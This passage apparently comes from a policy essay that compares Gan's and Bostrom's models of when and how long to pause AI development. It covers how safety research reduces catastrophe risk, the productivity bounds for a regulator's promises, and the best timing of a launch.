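When Gan allows for learning, it accounts for most of the benefit. He considers a 12-month pause at the start, during which the laboratory moves all its computing power for capability research to safety. The laboratory then follows its original schedule exactly a year late. Its total computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only one-eighth of the total instead of one-half.

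This laboratory chooses not to catch up after the pause, so its progress is never faster than it would have been without one, and the value of p makes no difference. With the fitted learning rate and full transfer, the pause cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 15%, compared with about 70% for the pause in which nobody learned. The closest equivalent for withheld designs is to release them slowly enough to keep overall progress at its normal speed.

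The next table shows what happens if half of all safety knowledge stops working between the start and the finish, or if research productivity triples as models improve.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
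| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Losing half the knowledge reduces the pause's benefit by about 15 points, but a pause still removes far more risk than it adds in every row. Better models alone do not justify waiting, because knowledge gained early protects more of the path. Waiting more than a couple of months is worthwhile only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, choosing the best month adds only three points.

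These results apply to a complete pause with a large increase in safety research. An architecture restriction alone provides neither, so its benefits would probably be smaller. It could also lead to a greater loss of knowledge, all at once, when developers switched to the new design.

### How productive safety research has to be

A government might want to promise that AI will stay below a certain level of danger and that the delay will be short enough to keep a lead over rivals. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the government to keep both promises. In his scenario, the hazard may never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

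Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety research and learning proceeds at the fitted rate. The laboratory has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted rate, 30 months is too short for any policy to keep both promises.

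That figure is a minimum, because the calculation sets aside no computing power for building the final model. Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted rate. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule while putting all spare computing power into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. It is not known whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

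How well safety knowledge transfers matters a great deal here. If half of it fades as capability rises, the same policy requires productivity 1.07 times the fitted rate, so a government that trusted the fitted rate would narrowly fail to keep its promises. A new architecture could have a larger or smaller effect, but a regulator who ignored that effect might approve a release based on safety methods that no longer worked.

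Gan's bounds are less sensitive than his probabilities to the assumed level of danger. If the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, and the monthly limit falls to match, the bounds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. But both are multiples of a learning rate that nobody has observed. A government could use them to work out what it would need to find out, but not to judge whether current safety research is good enough.

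### When studying the real system is worth most

Bostrom approaches timing from a different direction. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that a launch might kill everyone but waiting means that people continue to die of ordinary causes. In his simplest model, safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch, and the best waiting time is

wait = (1/a) × ln[P × (d + a) / (d − d′)]

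P is the risk of an immediate launch, and a is the yearly rate at which research reduces it. He sets the yearly death rate at d = 1/40 before a successful launch and d′ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Putting Gan's 75% risk and learning rate into this formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. At half that learning rate, the wait is about 5.5 years, and at one-twentieth it is almost 17. But at one-hundredth, it falls to about eight years, because waiting then adds so little safety. The figures are only illustrative, since Bostrom treats the danger as a single event at launch while Gan spreads it over time. But they show that slow safety progress can be a reason for either a longer or a shorter delay.

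Bostrom's more detailed model divides development into phases. Before AI reaches general human-level ability, safety researchers make moderate progress, because they don't yet know the exact algorithms and architectures the final system will use. Once that system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the original pace, and then very slow progress because the remaining problems are so hard.

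A pause is therefore worth most just after the real system becomes available and before developers deploy it widely. For many combinations of risk and research speed, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. In some cases, speeding up the earlier phase is even worthwhile, because this productive period then starts sooner.

The AI Futures Project agrees that time late in development is more valuable, because it expects the risk of moving too quickly to be higher then and the AI systems available for safety research to be better. Gan's results favour an earlier pause partly because he counts the hazard of keeping a dangerous model in operation. His starting point is also fairly late, when AI can already automate software engineering. In his basic version, Bostrom treats a system that developers have built but not deployed as adding no danger of its own, although he also considers the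 possibility that the world might become more dangerous around that time.

For a withheld architecture, the phased model gives some support to the critics. Safety researchers make a burst of progress when they can study the real system, but if they can't work with the new design, that burst would begin only when the restriction ended, just as developers began racing to use it. A government could give safety researchers a head start by letting them test full-scale versions for some months before anyone could deploy them. This would resemble Bostrom's late pause, provided that developers could keep the test models secure.

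Bostrom also examines tests that give some information about how dangerous the system is. Researchers run a new test whenever their work has cut the risk by another 20%. Very dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. In his calculations, this does better than any launch date fixed in advance. Regulators can respond to test results in this way if they lift a restriction in stages, but not if it has a set expiry date.
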